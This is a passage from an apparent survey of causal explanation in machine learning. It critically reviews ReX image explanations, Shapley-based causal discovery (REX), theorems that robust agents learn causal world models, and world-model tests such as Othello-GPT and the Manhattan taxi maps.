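One of the difficulties in the loan example doesn't arise with images, because masking one pixel doesn't change any of the others. ReX, the tool that highlighted an eyeball in the brain scan, takes advantage of this. ReX's *Background information* states the working assumption that changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs can reveal how the model makes decisions.

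Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, let each pixel show either its original colour or a fixed masking colour. An explanation is a set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the original label when all other pixels are masked, and that no longer is if any of its pixels are removed. They prove that this matches Halpern's definition when the starting point is a fully masked image that gets a different label. Masking those pixels is then an actual cause of the classifier not giving the original label.

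Because the pixels are independent, there is no need to hold any other variables fixed. The part of Halpern's theory that solved Alice's case therefore does no work here, and the definition reduces to finding a minimal sufficient set. Finding one exactly is still impractical for a real image, so ReX approximates:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test which combinations of them are enough for the label.
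2. Give each rectangle a "responsibility" of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. Two rectangles that are enough only together get ½ each.
3. Divide the responsible rectangles again in the same way. If two are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
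4. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
5. Start with a masked image and reveal pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

An explanation from ReX is always sufficient for the label, but it may contain a few unnecessary pixels and may be one of several. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", but so was the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one. A picture of a starfish had four separate explanations. The classifier might therefore keep its label if someone masked only the pixels in one explanation. ReX shows what is enough for the label, which is different from what the label depended on in the original image.

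Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers and four sets of images. ReX found the smallest sufficient sets in all 12 combinations. For example, with the standard classifier ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs, ReX needed 3.3% of the image on average, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's internal layers, and 6.5% for LIME, which doesn't. The test somewhat favours ReX because the other tools don't search for sufficient sets, so the researchers had to apply ReX's last step to those tools' rankings.

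A better test used pictures with an added patch that did not change the label, so the patch should be irrelevant. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

Results on other measures were more mixed than the paper's claim of superior performance suggests. When the researchers revealed pixels in order of rank and tracked the classifier's confidence, ReX did best in seven of the 12 combinations and LIME in the other five. When they removed the top-ranked pixels instead, confidence fell more slowly for ReX than for several other tools. Chockler and colleagues argue that the removal test is a poor measure, since confidence should stay high if an image contains several sufficient sets of pixels. Their argument is reasonable, and the starfish example supports it.

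The pixels that ReX finds, like the eyeball in the brain scan, cause only the classifier's output. Chockler and colleagues state explicitly that the classifier responds to the data, not to the things an image represents. They also plan to apply ReX to tabular data. The assumption that inputs don't affect one another would still suit questions about the model there, but using the results as advice would cause the same problem as in the loan example.

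### Changing one aspect of a review

Masking is less useful for explaining how a language model responds to a concept. A restaurant review, for instance, may describe the quality of the food in several phrases, and deleting them leaves a review that doesn't mention the food instead of one that criticises it.

CEBaB, a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses restaurant reviews that people have edited to change one aspect of the visit. Researchers run a model on both versions of a review and measure the effect of the edit as the difference between the model's outputs. They can then compare an explanation method's estimate with the measured effect. If a model predicts 4.5 stars for a review that praises the food and 3 stars for an edited version that complains about it, the effect is −1.5 stars, and a method that estimates −0.5 is off by one star.

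This provides a measured answer to check explanation methods against, which most tests of feature attributions lack. It relies on the editors to change only the chosen aspect. A diner who disliked the food might also have been harsher about the service, and an edit that leaves the service alone excludes that effect. Like the nearest-change explanation of a loan decision, the comparison therefore measures how the model responds to one change with the rest held constant, not how much bad food would have lowered the diner's own rating.

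### What people conclude about the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations change what people believe about causes in the world. They asked 93 people from the UK and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. They divided the participants into three groups:

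- The first group learned nothing about an AI system.
- The second read that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

The factors included plausible causes of a high salary (an advanced degree), plausible effects (a penthouse apartment) and things with no obvious connection to salary. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether people with it would earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

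People who read the explanations gave significantly higher recommendation ratings than either other group, but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. The explanations therefore seem to have affected beliefs about causes without making the AI system's factors look more predictive. For degrees and the choice between the public and private sectors, the groups' recommendations did not differ significantly, perhaps because people already considered these to be causes, so their ratings had little room to rise.

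In a second experiment with 271 people, half the participants in each group read a warning. For those who received explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations rather than the causes of a higher salary. The explanations again raised the recommendation ratings when there was no warning, but with the warning the ratings were significantly lower and did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

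The effect in the first experiment was small. Tešić and Hahn made up the explanations for the study, and each mentioned one factor, while real explanations often combine several. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on subjects that people know less about, which seems plausible but needs testing. In the second experiment, the prediction alone raised recommendations compared with the group that read nothing about AI, so people may draw causal conclusions even without an explanation.

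A bank could easily add the warning to its letters. But the warning lowered the ratings for almost all the factors, which suggests that it made people more cautious in general. It would not help Tom work out that a degree is more likely than an office plant to raise his salary.

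## Can explanation tools help to discover a causal graph?

The people advising Tom drew causal conclusions from explanations of an AI system without meaning to. Some causal discovery methods do so on purpose. They train models to predict each variable from the others, explain those models, and turn the explanations into a causal graph. (Causal SHAP works in the opposite order, because Ng and colleagues estimate the graph first and compute attributions from it.)

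*REX* (Renero, Maestre and Ochoa, 2025) describes a method of this kind for tabular data. The method is unrelated to ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built to explain image classifiers. It uses Shapley values as a rough measure of conditional dependence and gets the rest of the graph by other means. Renero and colleagues warn against reading Shapley values as causal.

### How REX builds a graph

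REX assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. It works as follows:

1. Fit the models. Rescale every variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each variable, train a neural network and an XGBoost model to predict it from all the others.
2. Explain them. Draw a random subset of the data and compute the Shapley value of every input to every model.
3. Select candidates. For each target variable, group the inputs that have similar Shapley values, and keep the group with the highest average.
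4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times. Keep an edge if a large enough share of the rounds selected it. The edges have no direction yet.
5. Direct the edges. For each edge, predict each variable from the other and test whether the errors are independent of the predictor. Draw the arrow in the direction that passes.
6. Merge the graphs. The neural networks and the XGBoost models each produce a graph, and REX combines their arrows. If the result contains loops or two-way arrows, it reverses or deletes arrows, using a score based on Shapley values, until none remain.

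### What Shapley values show about neighbours

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, proved the theorem that REX uses to justify step 3. They measure a feature's contribution by how much it improves the best possible prediction of a target. Under faithfulness, a neighbour of the target, meaning a variable joined to it by an arrow, always improves the prediction, whichever other features are already known. Any other feature adds nothing given at least one set of other features. A single contribution of zero therefore rules out an edge, and PC deletes edges on the same principle.

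The Shapley value averages these contributions, and the average can hide the zero. In an example from Ma and Tourani, three independent causes A, B and C each affect both T and S, but T and S don't affect each other:

- T ← A + B + C + N₁
- S ← A + B + C + N₂

The causes and the noise terms are each normally distributed with a variance of 4. The table shows how many percentage points of the variance in T each feature explains when added to the others.

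| Other features already known | Added by S | Added by A, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 25.0 |
| One | 33.3 | 17.4 |
| Two | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Three | 0 | 12.5 |
| Shapley value (the mean) | 25.5 | 16.5 |

The zero shows that S is not a neighbour of T. But S has a higher Shapley value than A, B or C, the three direct causes. In another of their examples, an indirect cause scores 0.219, while the two direct causes it acts through score a combined 0.181.

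Renero and colleagues approximate a Shapley value by multiplying how much a feature contributes, when it contributes anything, by how often it does so. For S these are 34 points and 75%, and for A they are 16.5 points and 100%. Only the percentage reveals whether a feature is a neighbour, and the product doesn't show that percentage. Looking at every contribution separately, which Renero and colleagues suggest for future work, would solve this problem. However, with 25 variables, each input has more than 8 million contributions to each target.

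REX's Shapley values differ from those in the theorem. They describe how one fitted model uses its inputs, and Renero and colleagues say that REX uses the interventional version, which gives marginal values. Using marginal values removes some errors. For example, a perfect model of T would use only A, B and C, so the marginal value of S would be 0. Other errors would remain even with a perfect model. In the thermometer example, the perfect model of a patient's fever uses the room temperature, although no arrow joins the two.

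Renero and colleagues tested XGBoost on simulated data with three variables, where Z is a neighbour of the target Y and X is not. The scores are average absolute Shapley values over 50 runs.

| True graph | Score for X | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Z causes both X and Y | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| X causes Z, which causes Y | 0.426 | 0.372 |
| X and Y both cause Z | 0.556 | 0.873 |

X scored highly every time, and in the chain it scored higher than the direct cause. The first two graphs were hard cases because X was almost a copy of Z, so the trees could use either. *FADO* (2026) introduces a network trained on simulated SCMs to estimate the effects of interventions directly. One of its examples uses the first graph, but there the confounded feature is not predictive because the model also receives the confounder. Whether a false neighbour gets a high score therefore depends partly on the data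 and the fitted model.

Renero and colleagues see their results as support for Shapley values, because the values reflect a feature's usefulness in many contexts rather than one. This is an advantage when measuring predictive value, but it seems more like a drawback when searching for edges, because a single context in which X adds nothing should rule X out.

### Where the arrows get their direction

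Ma and Tourani's theorem does not distinguish direct causes from direct effects, so a high Shapley value for fever in a model that predicts infection would be equally compatible with an arrow in either direction. REX gets its directions mainly from step 5, which assumes an additive noise model. An analyst could run the same test on edges from PC or any other source without explaining a model.

The test can't direct the edge between X₁ and X₂ in the normal example, because both directions pass. It also uses only two variables at a time, so a third variable that affects both can make the errors depend on the predictor in both directions, even if that third variable is in the data. If step 3 wrongly joins two independent causes of a common effect, as it might in the last row of the table, step 5 won't expose the mistake, because predicting either cause from the other leaves errors that are independent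 of the predictor.

Shapley values affect the arrows' directions only in step 6, through a score called the SHAP discrepancy. This score is the share of the effect's variance left unexplained when the Shapley values of a proposed cause are used as predictions of the effect. A low discrepancy counts in an arrow's favor in REX. In the normal example, the discrepancy is 0.75 in both directions, so it can't break the tie.

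When the discrepancy differs between the two directions, it favours the one in which prediction is easier, which can be the wrong one. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection that raises a blood marker from between 0 and 10 to between 20 and 40. The marker predicts the infection perfectly, so an arrow from marker to infection has a discrepancy of 0. The infection predicts the marker only roughly, so the correct arrow has a discrepancy of about 0.12 if the marker's values are evenly spread within each range. The comparison therefore favours the wrong arrow. REX is meant for continuous variables, but this can happen with them too. In an illustration by Renero and colleagues, the discrepancies suggest that each of two variables could be a direct cause of the other.

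### Results on simulated data

Renero and colleagues simulated 200 datasets with 10, 15, 20 or 25 variables and 500 cases each. The effects were linear, polynomial, S-shaped or one of two kinds of random smooth curve. The noise was always normally distributed, and there were no hidden confounders.

REX's average F1 was 0.71. With the neural networks alone it was 0.58, and with XGBoost alone 0.59, so merging the two graphs accounts for much of the result. They also ran six rivals:

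- PC, LiNGAM and NOTEARS
- FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes
- GES, which searches for the equivalence class that best fits the data
- CAM, which fits additive noise models with curved effects

On the datasets with 10 variables, REX had a higher F1 than most rival methods, but several of these were at a disadvantage. LiNGAM needs non-normal noise. Reisach and colleagues had shown that NOTEARS does badly on rescaled data. PC, FCI and GES can leave an edge undirected, but only correctly directed edges earned credit in the scoring. REX also tuned its models to each dataset, whereas every rival except NOTEARS ran with default settings.

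CAM is the most informative comparison because it makes an assumption about noise similar to REX's. Renero and colleagues report that CAM's precision (the share of its arrows that are correct) was close to REX's, and its recall (the share of true arrows it found) was higher. CAM, which doesn't use Shapley values, would therefore be at least as good as REX on these datasets.

REX's scores varied most on the linear and polynomial data. This is expected for the linear data, because all the variables are jointly normal and so give step 5 no information to use.

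Renero and colleagues rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, so sorting the variables by variance couldn't reveal the causal order in these datasets. A related pattern may have survived the rescaling. Variables late in the causal order often get most of their variation from earlier ones, which makes them easier to predict. The SHAP discrepancy favours arrows that point at easily predicted variables, so REX could benefit from this pattern. Renero and colleagues don't report checking for it.

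REX got its best result on a simulated 12-variable dataset about debt relief, where its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.61 for GES, the next best method.

### Results on the Sachs data

The Sachs data cover 11 signalling molecules. Renero and colleagues graded each method against a published graph, which they call widely accepted but simplified.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
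| REX | 0.952 | 0.471 | 0.629 |
| FCI | 0.667 | 0.421 | 0.516 |
| PC | 0.462 | 0.316 | 0.376 |
| CAM | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.353 |
| GES | 0.200 | 0.421 | 0.273 |
| NOTEARS | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.270 |
| LiNGAM | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.134 |

REX's precision is high, but it missed more than half of the arrows. Its lead in recall over FCI and GES may also be an artefact of being graded against a smaller graph. REX's recall of 0.471 is 8 out of 17, while the recalls of FCI, PC, GES, NOTEARS and LiNGAM all match fractions of 19. These are rounded averages, but they suggest that the graph used to grade REX had two fewer arrows. If so, REX, FCI and GES each found about eight correct arrows, and REX's advantage would be that it drew almost no wrong ones, compared with about four for FCI and 32 for GES.

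Renero and colleagues also gave every method some information about the direction of the arrows. They divided the molecules into a group of five and a group of six, and ruled out arrows from the second group to the first. This settles the direction for 30 of the 55 possible pairs, so the result provides little evidence of how well REX's noise test directs arrows in real data.

Renero and colleagues also counted the pairs of molecules for which a graph would imply the wrong result of an intervention. The 11 molecules form 110 pairs, counting each direction separately. REX got 39 wrong and FCI 36, a difference within the variation between runs. So a graph in which nearly every arrow was correct still implied the wrong result for about a third of the pairs.

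All of these scores come from REX's developers. They have published their code and simulated datasets, so other researchers can check them.

### Graphs from forecasting models

Renero and colleagues write that no existing causal discovery method used explainability to derive a graph, but this overlooks work on time series. Seven months before they released the first version of REX, Kong, Li and colleagues (2024) extracted causal graphs by explaining a forecasting model in *CausalFormer*. *CausalFormer* also describes an earlier method, TCDF, that derives a graph partly from a network's attention weights, which control how strongly the network draws on each part of its input.

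Time series have an advantage over the tables that REX uses, because a cause can't come after its effect. If a model predicts today's values from past ones, every arrow must run forward in time. The economist Clive Granger used this idea in 1969. In his sense, X causes Y if past values of X improve a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove a more general version. For each past value x, they measure how sensitive the forecast distribution of the next value y is to a small change in x:

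H = E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²]

They show that H is above zero exactly when x is a direct cause of y, under four main assumptions:

- Hidden variables don't create false dependences between the series.
- Every effect takes at least one time step.
- The model receives enough of the past to include every direct cause.
- Faithfulness holds.

In practice, they train a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to forecast all the series. They then trace each forecast back through the network's layers to score the inputs, and keep the highest-scoring ones as causes. In their simulations, this approach matched or beat existing methods such as PCMCI, a version of PC for time series.

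The title overstates the transformer's role. Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the conditional distribution would work. The theorem's causal conclusions come from the order of time and the four assumptions, and a model can forecast well even when those assumptions are false. Suppose storms usually reach one town the day before they reach another, and the data contain only the rainfall in each town. Rain in the first town helps to predict rain in the second, so an accurate model will be sensitive to it and the method will draw an arrow from the first town to the second. Yet seeding the clouds over the first town would not necessarily bring rain to the second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot model hidden variables or effects within a single time step.

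Attention weights are less reliable than gradients for discovering a causal graph. Wang and colleagues don't use them as explanations because deep networks mix information from many inputs, so a large weight on one position needn't mean that the original input there strongly affected the forecast. Kong and colleagues object that attention weights leave out the network's other layers. Their method traces relevance back through the whole network. It also looks for effects within a single time step, where time order can't distinguish cause from effect.

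The rule that turns scores into arrows can itself create errors. *Transforming Causality* (2025) describes a method that nudges each input slightly up and down, records how much the forecast changes, and rescales these changes so that the strongest effect scores 1. It then keeps every arrow that scores above a user-chosen threshold. Because the strongest effect always scores 1, the method will draw an arrow even if none of the series affect one another. Wang and colleagues' main rule keeps a fixed number of causes for each variable, even if the variable has no causes.

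### What a fair test would include

REX's results show that the whole procedure can work on suitable data, but not how much the Shapley values contribute. Researchers could test this by replacing step 3 with PC's independence tests, changing the other steps as little as possible, and comparing the scores. If the scores barely changed, the method would not need the explanations.

The simulated data should include hidden confounders. Researchers can create these by deleting a common cause from the data after simulating it, and then count how often each method draws an arrow between the variables that the deleted cause affected. They should also include variables that have no causes, to detect rules that always identify a cause.

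Rescaling every variable, as Renero and colleagues did, should be standard. Tests should also include two simple baselines, one that orders the variables by variance and one that orders them by how well the other variables predict each one. A method that can't beat both may only be exploiting an artifact of how the data were simulated.

For real data, the best check is a set of interventions withheld from the methods. Researchers would set one variable at a time, record which others change, and compare these changes with those each graph implies. The Causal Chambers devices are well suited to this, and seven of the real datasets in *CausalArena* already include experimental data.

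## Does a model that predicts well learn the causal structure of the world?

REX explains models that learned only to predict, and it needs other tests to determine the direction of its causal arrows. If a model also learned which variables cause which by learning to predict, a correct explanation of the model would describe the world too. In theory, a system must learn causal relations to cope with enough changes in its environment, but it can predict as well as possible without them if conditions stay the same. Experiments on trained networks have given mixed results.

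### Reading a causal graph from an agent's choices

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that chooses well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The changes are interventions that set a variable to a fixed value, shift it or reverse it, or lotteries that pick one of several such interventions at random.

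An invented game shows how the proof works. Two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time, and they match 80% of the time. Either A controls B or B controls A, and the records look the same in both cases. An agent that can't see the lamps bets on whether B is on. A correct bet pays 2 if B is on and 1 if B is off, so betting "on" is better when the probability that B is on is above one third.

Now suppose someone switches A on with probability q and otherwise switches B off. The agent learns q but not which of the two she did.

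- If A controls B, switching A on gives B an 80% chance of being on. The overall chance is 0.8 × q, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when q reaches 0.42.
- If B controls A, switching A on leaves B's chance at 50%. The overall chance is 0.5 × q, so the best bet changes when q reaches 0.67.

An observer can try many values of q and find the one at which the agent changes its bet. Dividing one third by that value gives the chance that B is on after someone switches A on. A similar lottery gives the chance that B is on after someone switches A off. These chances are 80% and 20% if A controls B, and both are 50% if it doesn't, so comparing them shows whether A affects B.

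Richens and Everitt extend this method to any number of variables. They prove that a perfect agent's choices almost always determine the whole causal graph upstream of its payoff, including variables the agent never observes, along with all the probabilities. The choices may reveal nothing about variables outside that part of the graph. In the game, they wouldn't show whether B controls A, because A would then have no effect on the payoff.

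Real agents make mistakes, which Richens and Everitt measure by regret, the amount by which an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. If A controls B and the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, the agent's bet could change anywhere between q = 0.375 and q = 0.458. The observer's estimate of the 80% could then be anywhere from 73% to 89%. With errors of this size, the observer can miss arrows with weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any such change.

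### Why good predictions are not enough

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent keeps its regret low under every intervention of this kind, on every variable that affects the payoff, and under every lottery among them.
- The agent knows which intervention or lottery is in force.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
- The agent's actions don't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff.
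- No single way of acting is best in every version of the environment.
- The observer knows the list of variables and how the payoff depends on them.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) relax one of these assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove a version of the result for agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and transforms products.

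A model that predicts well in one unchanging set of conditions can still have high regret under interventions. In the lamp example, the rule "B matches A" is right 80% of the time whichever lamp is in control, and no rule based on A does better. If someone then sets A by tossing a coin, the rule is still right 80% of the time when A controls B, but only 50% when B controls A. Coping with the change therefore requires knowing which lamp is in control.

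Richens and Everitt describe this kind of requirement as a causal discovery problem hidden in adapting to new conditions. If the training data and the training method's built-in assumptions don't identify the graph, training can't reliably produce an agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents could be a powerful resource for causal discovery. But someone has to check that the agent's regret really is low, which means carrying out the interventions and comparing payoffs, and those experiments would already reveal much of the graph. The idea seems most useful when people have other reasons to trust the agent, as they might with a doctor who has made good decisions on many different wards.

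The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to detect changes with their own senses, whereas the theorem's agent receives a direct description of them. Richens and Everitt reply in their paper that adapting to a change is easier for an agent that knows what the change is, so any knowledge needed in the easier case is also needed in the harder one. Their reply is correct, but it may be that few real agents meet the theorem's conditions in either case.

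The post also objects that the theorem relates an agent's behaviour to the causal structure of the world but establishes nothing about the agent's internal causal structure. This objection matters more for explainable AI. A lookup table with the right bet for every lottery would satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the graph of the lamps from the table's answers, even though no part of the table would represent a lamp or an arrow.

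### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about agents that face new goals in one environment, rather than changes to the environment. Here a world model is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action.

The proof again uses the point at which a choice changes. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. An observer asks the robot to choose, by its first action, between two goals for its next ten pushes: at most k successes, or more than k. The better choice is "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. If the robot chooses well, the observer can therefore infer from the value of k at which its choice changes that the chance is about 70%.

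The guarantee is tighter for agents that can handle longer goals. Suppose an agent's chance of reaching any goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance, and the true transition probability is 50%. The observer's estimate is then within 7.5 percentage points of the true value if the agent can handle goals with 101 successive parts, and within 2.4 points if it can handle 1,001. Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

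They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Transition probabilities are causal in that they describe the effects of the agent's own actions, but they needn't show which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. If a button resets both lamps, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing how often each combination follows a press, without knowing which lamp controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

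Cifuentes (2026) extends the result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proving it for agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) qualify it in *World Models in Pieces*, arguing that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that considers only its current state and its goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal.

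Lu and colleagues propose certifying each transition separately. In the example with a probability of 50% and goals with 101 parts, a certified estimate is within 3.7 percentage points of the true value, about half the earlier figure. However, their algorithm checks the agent's choices against a known transition probability, so it can show where an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment is reliable but can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar one works.

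Most models learn a single task, and these theorems guarantee much less about them. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) analyses agents that are optimal for one reward and notes that their behaviour doesn't contain full information about the environment. Their internals may contain more information than their actions do. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions for recovering an environment's dynamics from an agent's estimates of future reward, but again the agent must have learned to pursue many goals.

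### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by flipping them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has 25 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and that over 99% of its moves are legal.

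To test whether the network tracked the state of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small models that predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the board state. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which suggested that the network stored the board state in a complicated form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents the board in a simple form. It marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, whereas earlier probes had looked for black and white. A probe can therefore miss information if the researcher chooses the wrong categories. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report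 that the models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples.

A network might contain a readable board without using it to choose moves. The original researchers tested this by editing Othello-GPT's internal activity to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit it. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the range of the training data, and compare the network's response to that of a causal model.

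Richens and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind may be circular, because requiring an agent to respond consistently to such edits is already close to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection seems too harsh for Othello-GPT, because the edits could have left its moves unchanged. Richens and colleagues also point out that a representation of the current state is less than a model of how states change.

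Othello-GPT is strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a representation of the process behind it. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, the moves appear in order, and no hidden common cause affects them. To learn the rules from such lists, a network doesn't have to choose between causal graphs that fit the data equally well.

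### A map of Manhattan

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

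Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept the continuations that are possible in one state and reject them in the other. The random model scores zero at finding those distinguishing continuations.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three kinds of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

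Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, from which a driver can go west. If the model gives "west" a probability of 5% after the first route and 0.1% after the second, it is treating one corner as two. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts a direction as accepted if its probability is above 1%, so "west" would be accepted after the first route but not the second.

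The transformers did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were valid, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the tests on sequences showed their maps were incoherent. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from each model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' ability to plan routes also broke down when the researchers added detours.

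The detours matter most for causal structure because a forced turn is an intervention on the route. A driver with a correct map can recover from a wrong turn, but a model that has learned only which directions usually follow one another may have no way to work out the rest of the route.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that using more layers substantially improved results on the same benchmark. That study used 48 layers, while the smaller of the original models had 12. It also changed the test routes so that they didn't require longer planning than the training routes. Otherwise, some apparent errors in a model's map could be errors in planning.

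### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated planets moving around a sun and trained the transformer on the planets' positions at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

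They then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples to predict the remaining forces, but this one predicted them poorly. Vafa and colleagues also searched for formulas that matched its predictions across many solar systems. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law, and different ones fitted different parts of the data.

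Part of this task may have been impossible. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the positions contain almost no information about mass, because the sun's gravity accelerates light and heavy planets almost equally and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. This could explain errors in the relative size of the forces on different planets. It doesn't obviously explain why the form of the law changed from one part of the data to another, since one can work out from the positions how the force varies along a single orbit.

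*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens, the units of data that a transformer processes, and that the reason remained unclear. More data of the same kind is therefore not an obvious fix.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. For Othello, it works roughly as follows:

1. Give each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
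2. Train the network further on a small number of labelled games.
3. Record its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels. Check whether games that reach the same board tend to get the same prediction, and whether games that reach different boards tend to get different ones.

The networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by the full position. This is compatible with the earlier results on Othello-GPT, because a network can represent the whole board and use it to choose moves, yet still treat two boards with the same legal moves as alike when it learns a new task. A poor score therefore shows that the network doesn't rely on the full position when generalising from a few examples, not that it lacks the information. This matters in practice, because models that scored better on the probe also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them for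 new tasks that depended on the true state.

### Language models that repeat causal claims

Language models raise a different problem because their training text contains explicit causal claims. A language model can answer that smoking causes cancer because many documents contain that statement. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models answer causal questions only by repeating such statements.

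Zečević and colleagues introduce the meta SCM, a structural causal model (SCM) whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. For example, the fact that temperature falls with altitude belongs to an SCM of the atmosphere, while a sentence reporting that fact belongs to the process by which people write about the atmosphere. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has learned correlations between such sentences rather than the causal relations themselves. They also found that the models they tested were weak even at repeating causal facts.

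The conjecture plausibly explains correct answers about familiar causes, but it doesn't support the stronger claim by Zečević and colleagues that language models "cannot be causal". Text includes reports of experiments, which contain information about interventions that ordinary observations lack. A system that combined several such reports correctly could answer a causal question that nobody had written about. Othello-GPT also suggests that training on sequences can produce more than repetition, since it learned to represent the board from lists of moves that never described it.

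A fair test would use questions whose answers don't appear in any text. A researcher could invent a machine with meaningless names for its parts, report what happened when someone changed each part, and ask about a combination that nobody tried. A model couldn't answer by repeating causal statements from its training text, so a correct answer would show that it can reason from the experiments in the question. It wouldn't show that the model could have discovered the machine's structure from observations alone.

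The experiments in *Causal Parrots* are also too old to settle what language models can do in 2026. Some current systems can run code and see the results, so they can carry out experiments as well as read about them.

A language model can help recover the world's causal structure by repeating what people have written about it. In the hospital example, the table could not show whether severity came before treatment, but a document describing the hospital's procedures could. If a language model repeats that document correctly, it supplies the missing information. The direction of the arrow then depends on whoever wrote the document, so any mistake they made about it will carry over to the graph.

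### What a pass or a failure supports

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction in familiar conditions | The model has learned correlations that hold in those conditions | The model has missed some of those correlations |
| A probe can read a variable from internal activity | The information is present, whether or not the model uses it | The information is absent, or the probe looked for it in the wrong form |
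| Editing that activity changes the output as expected | The model uses the information, at least in the cases tested | The model doesn't use it, or the edit didn't change the right activity |
| Continuations are consistent across sequences | The model distinguishes the same states as the world does | The model confuses different states or splits a single one |
| The model learns a related task from few examples | It generalises in line with the proposed structure | It generalises in some other way, though the information may be present |
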